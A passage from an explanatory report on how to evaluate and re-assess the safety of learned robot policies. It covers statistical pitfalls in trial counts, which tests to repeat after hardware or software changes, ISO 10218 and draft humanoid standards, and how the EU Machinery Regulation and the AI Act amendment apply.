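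All these figures assume independent trials. *Memory Without Curation* (2026) states this assumption explicitly and rearranges the scene at random before every real trial. If engineers instead test 15 arrangements of the table 20 times each, and harm depends only on the arrangement, 300 trials without harm provide little more information than 15, and up to 18% of arrangements could be dangerous. The trials must also resemble the robot's future work. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) bases its confidence intervals on scenes drawn at random from the conditions the evaluation is meant to cover. No interval can correct for a test that uses only light plastic cups if the robot will handle full glass ones.

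Trials that engineers used for tuning cannot count towards the result. Suppose they try ten controller settings, 20 times each, and every setting has a true success rate of 50%. The best of the ten will succeed 13 or more times by luck alone in about three-quarters of such experiments, but 20 fresh trials with the chosen setting would average ten successes.

Safety trials also have to start over when the controller changes. If the arm hits a dummy in trial 150 and engineers change the gain to fix the problem, the first 149 trials tested the old controller and no longer count. Domae and colleagues likewise recommend reporting trials used to improve the system separately from those used to measure it.

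### When to assess again

A robot's body can change after it has passed every test. Nguyen and colleagues list wear, maintenance, sensor drift and changes in body shape among the reasons a humanoid's policy may stop fitting its body. They argue that evaluation should follow a robot over time instead of testing one fixed version, and they propose measuring, among other things, how often updates make the robot less safe.

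Not every change requires all eight steps. The table is engineering judgement, based on which measurements each change could invalidate.

| Change | Checks to repeat |
|---|---|
| New gripper, fingers or tool, or a heavier load | All of them on this robot |
| Moved or replaced camera | Comparison, self-prediction if it uses the camera, filter, slow and full-speed runs, induced faults |
| New controller software, gains or command rate | Comparison, single commands, stopping, slow and full-speed runs, induced faults |
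| New policy version or normalisation statistics | Comparison, single commands, slow and full-speed runs, induced faults, every other body it serves |
| Replaced joint, repair or hard collision | Comparison, single commands, self-prediction, stopping, slow and full-speed runs |
| Another unit of the same model | All of them, though with experience from the first unit |
| People closer to the robot, or a new layout | Self-prediction near people, stopping, slow and full-speed runs |
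| Ordinary wear | Single commands and self-prediction on a schedule |

A rising residual should also prompt a check, even below the alarm threshold. The provider of a policy that runs over the internet, such as Dream-1, could change the model while nothing changes at the site. Customers therefore need a fixed version, or notice of each update in time to test it.

### What the rules require

The International Organization for Standardization published the current edition of ISO 10218 in February 2025. ISO (2025) describes Part 2 as covering the integration, commissioning, operation and maintenance of robots in industrial settings, so it is directly relevant to a robot with a new tool or task. Besides the stopping functions and contact limits, Part 2 calls for a normal stop, such as one at the end of a shift, that doesn't unintentionally release the load. Designers can depart from the default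 performance levels if they carry out a more comprehensive risk assessment.

On 7 September 2026 the European Commission listed both parts as harmonised standards, according to IBF Solutions. A manufacturer that follows them is presumed to meet the legal requirements they cover. But the listing is under the Machinery Directive of 2006, which a new regulation replaces on 20 January 2027, so manufacturers need to check whether the standards are also listed under the new law.

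Humanoids have no equivalent yet. IEEE (2025), an engineering association, noted that most robot standards assume machines that are fixed or stay upright without effort. Cutting a humanoid's power may make it fall, so an ordinary emergency stop can create a hazard. ISO is preparing ISO 25785-1 for industrial robots that must actively balance, but it is still a committee draft under consultation. The draft covers the robot and excludes homes and public places. A later Part 2 will cover integrating the robot into a workplace. ISO 13482, from 2014, covers service robots, and a final draft of its replacement is in the approval phase. In September 2026, Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026) reported on a guide to five ISO texts for humanoids and legged robots, none of which had been published when the guide was written.

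The new law is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation. It treats a company that makes a "substantial modification" to a machine as its manufacturer, with the duty to assess the risks and declare that the machine complies. The change can be physical or digital, so new software can qualify. But it must meet several conditions:

- It comes after the machine has gone on sale or into use, and the original manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
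- It affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
- It requires either new guards or protective devices that involve changing the safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

Suppose a company gives its robot a heavier tool and a new policy, and now needs a light curtain that stops the arm when someone reaches in. If the manufacturer didn't plan for this and the company has to modify the safety controller, it has probably made a substantial modification. If the new policy only makes the robot hit things more often, and the company can fix this by retraining the policy, the definition may not apply. So there can be technical reasons for a new assessment even when the legal definition isn't met. Copying a policy to a different arm can also create legal duties, because a company that builds a machine for its own use counts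 as a manufacturer.

Several of the Regulation's requirements match the tests above. A machine may not drop or throw what it holds, and nothing may prevent it from stopping once it has received a stop command. It must be able to show which software it needs to operate safely, and must collect evidence of changes to its software or configuration. If it has "self-evolving behaviour", its control system must keep it within its defined task and movement space. The Regulation's definitions don't include that term, so it is unclear whether a policy with fixed weights qualifies. Machines specially built for research and temporary use in laboratories are exempt.

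In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) removed machinery from the part of the AI Act whose high-risk rules apply directly. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, which must apply by 2 August 2028. These requirements will cover high-risk AI that serves as a safety component, which could include a learned system that detects people and stops the arm. A policy that only picks up cups may not be covered, because the amendment excludes AI intended solely for automation or convenience from the meaning of a safety function.

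Ståhl and Romani (2026) argue in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* that the delay leaves workers' safeguards uncertain. Manufacturers can rely on standards written for the AI Act in the meantime, but Ståhl and Romani object that standards cannot create protections that the law doesn't guarantee. The general duty to assess a machine's risks still applies during the delay, whether or not the machine's AI counts as a safety component.
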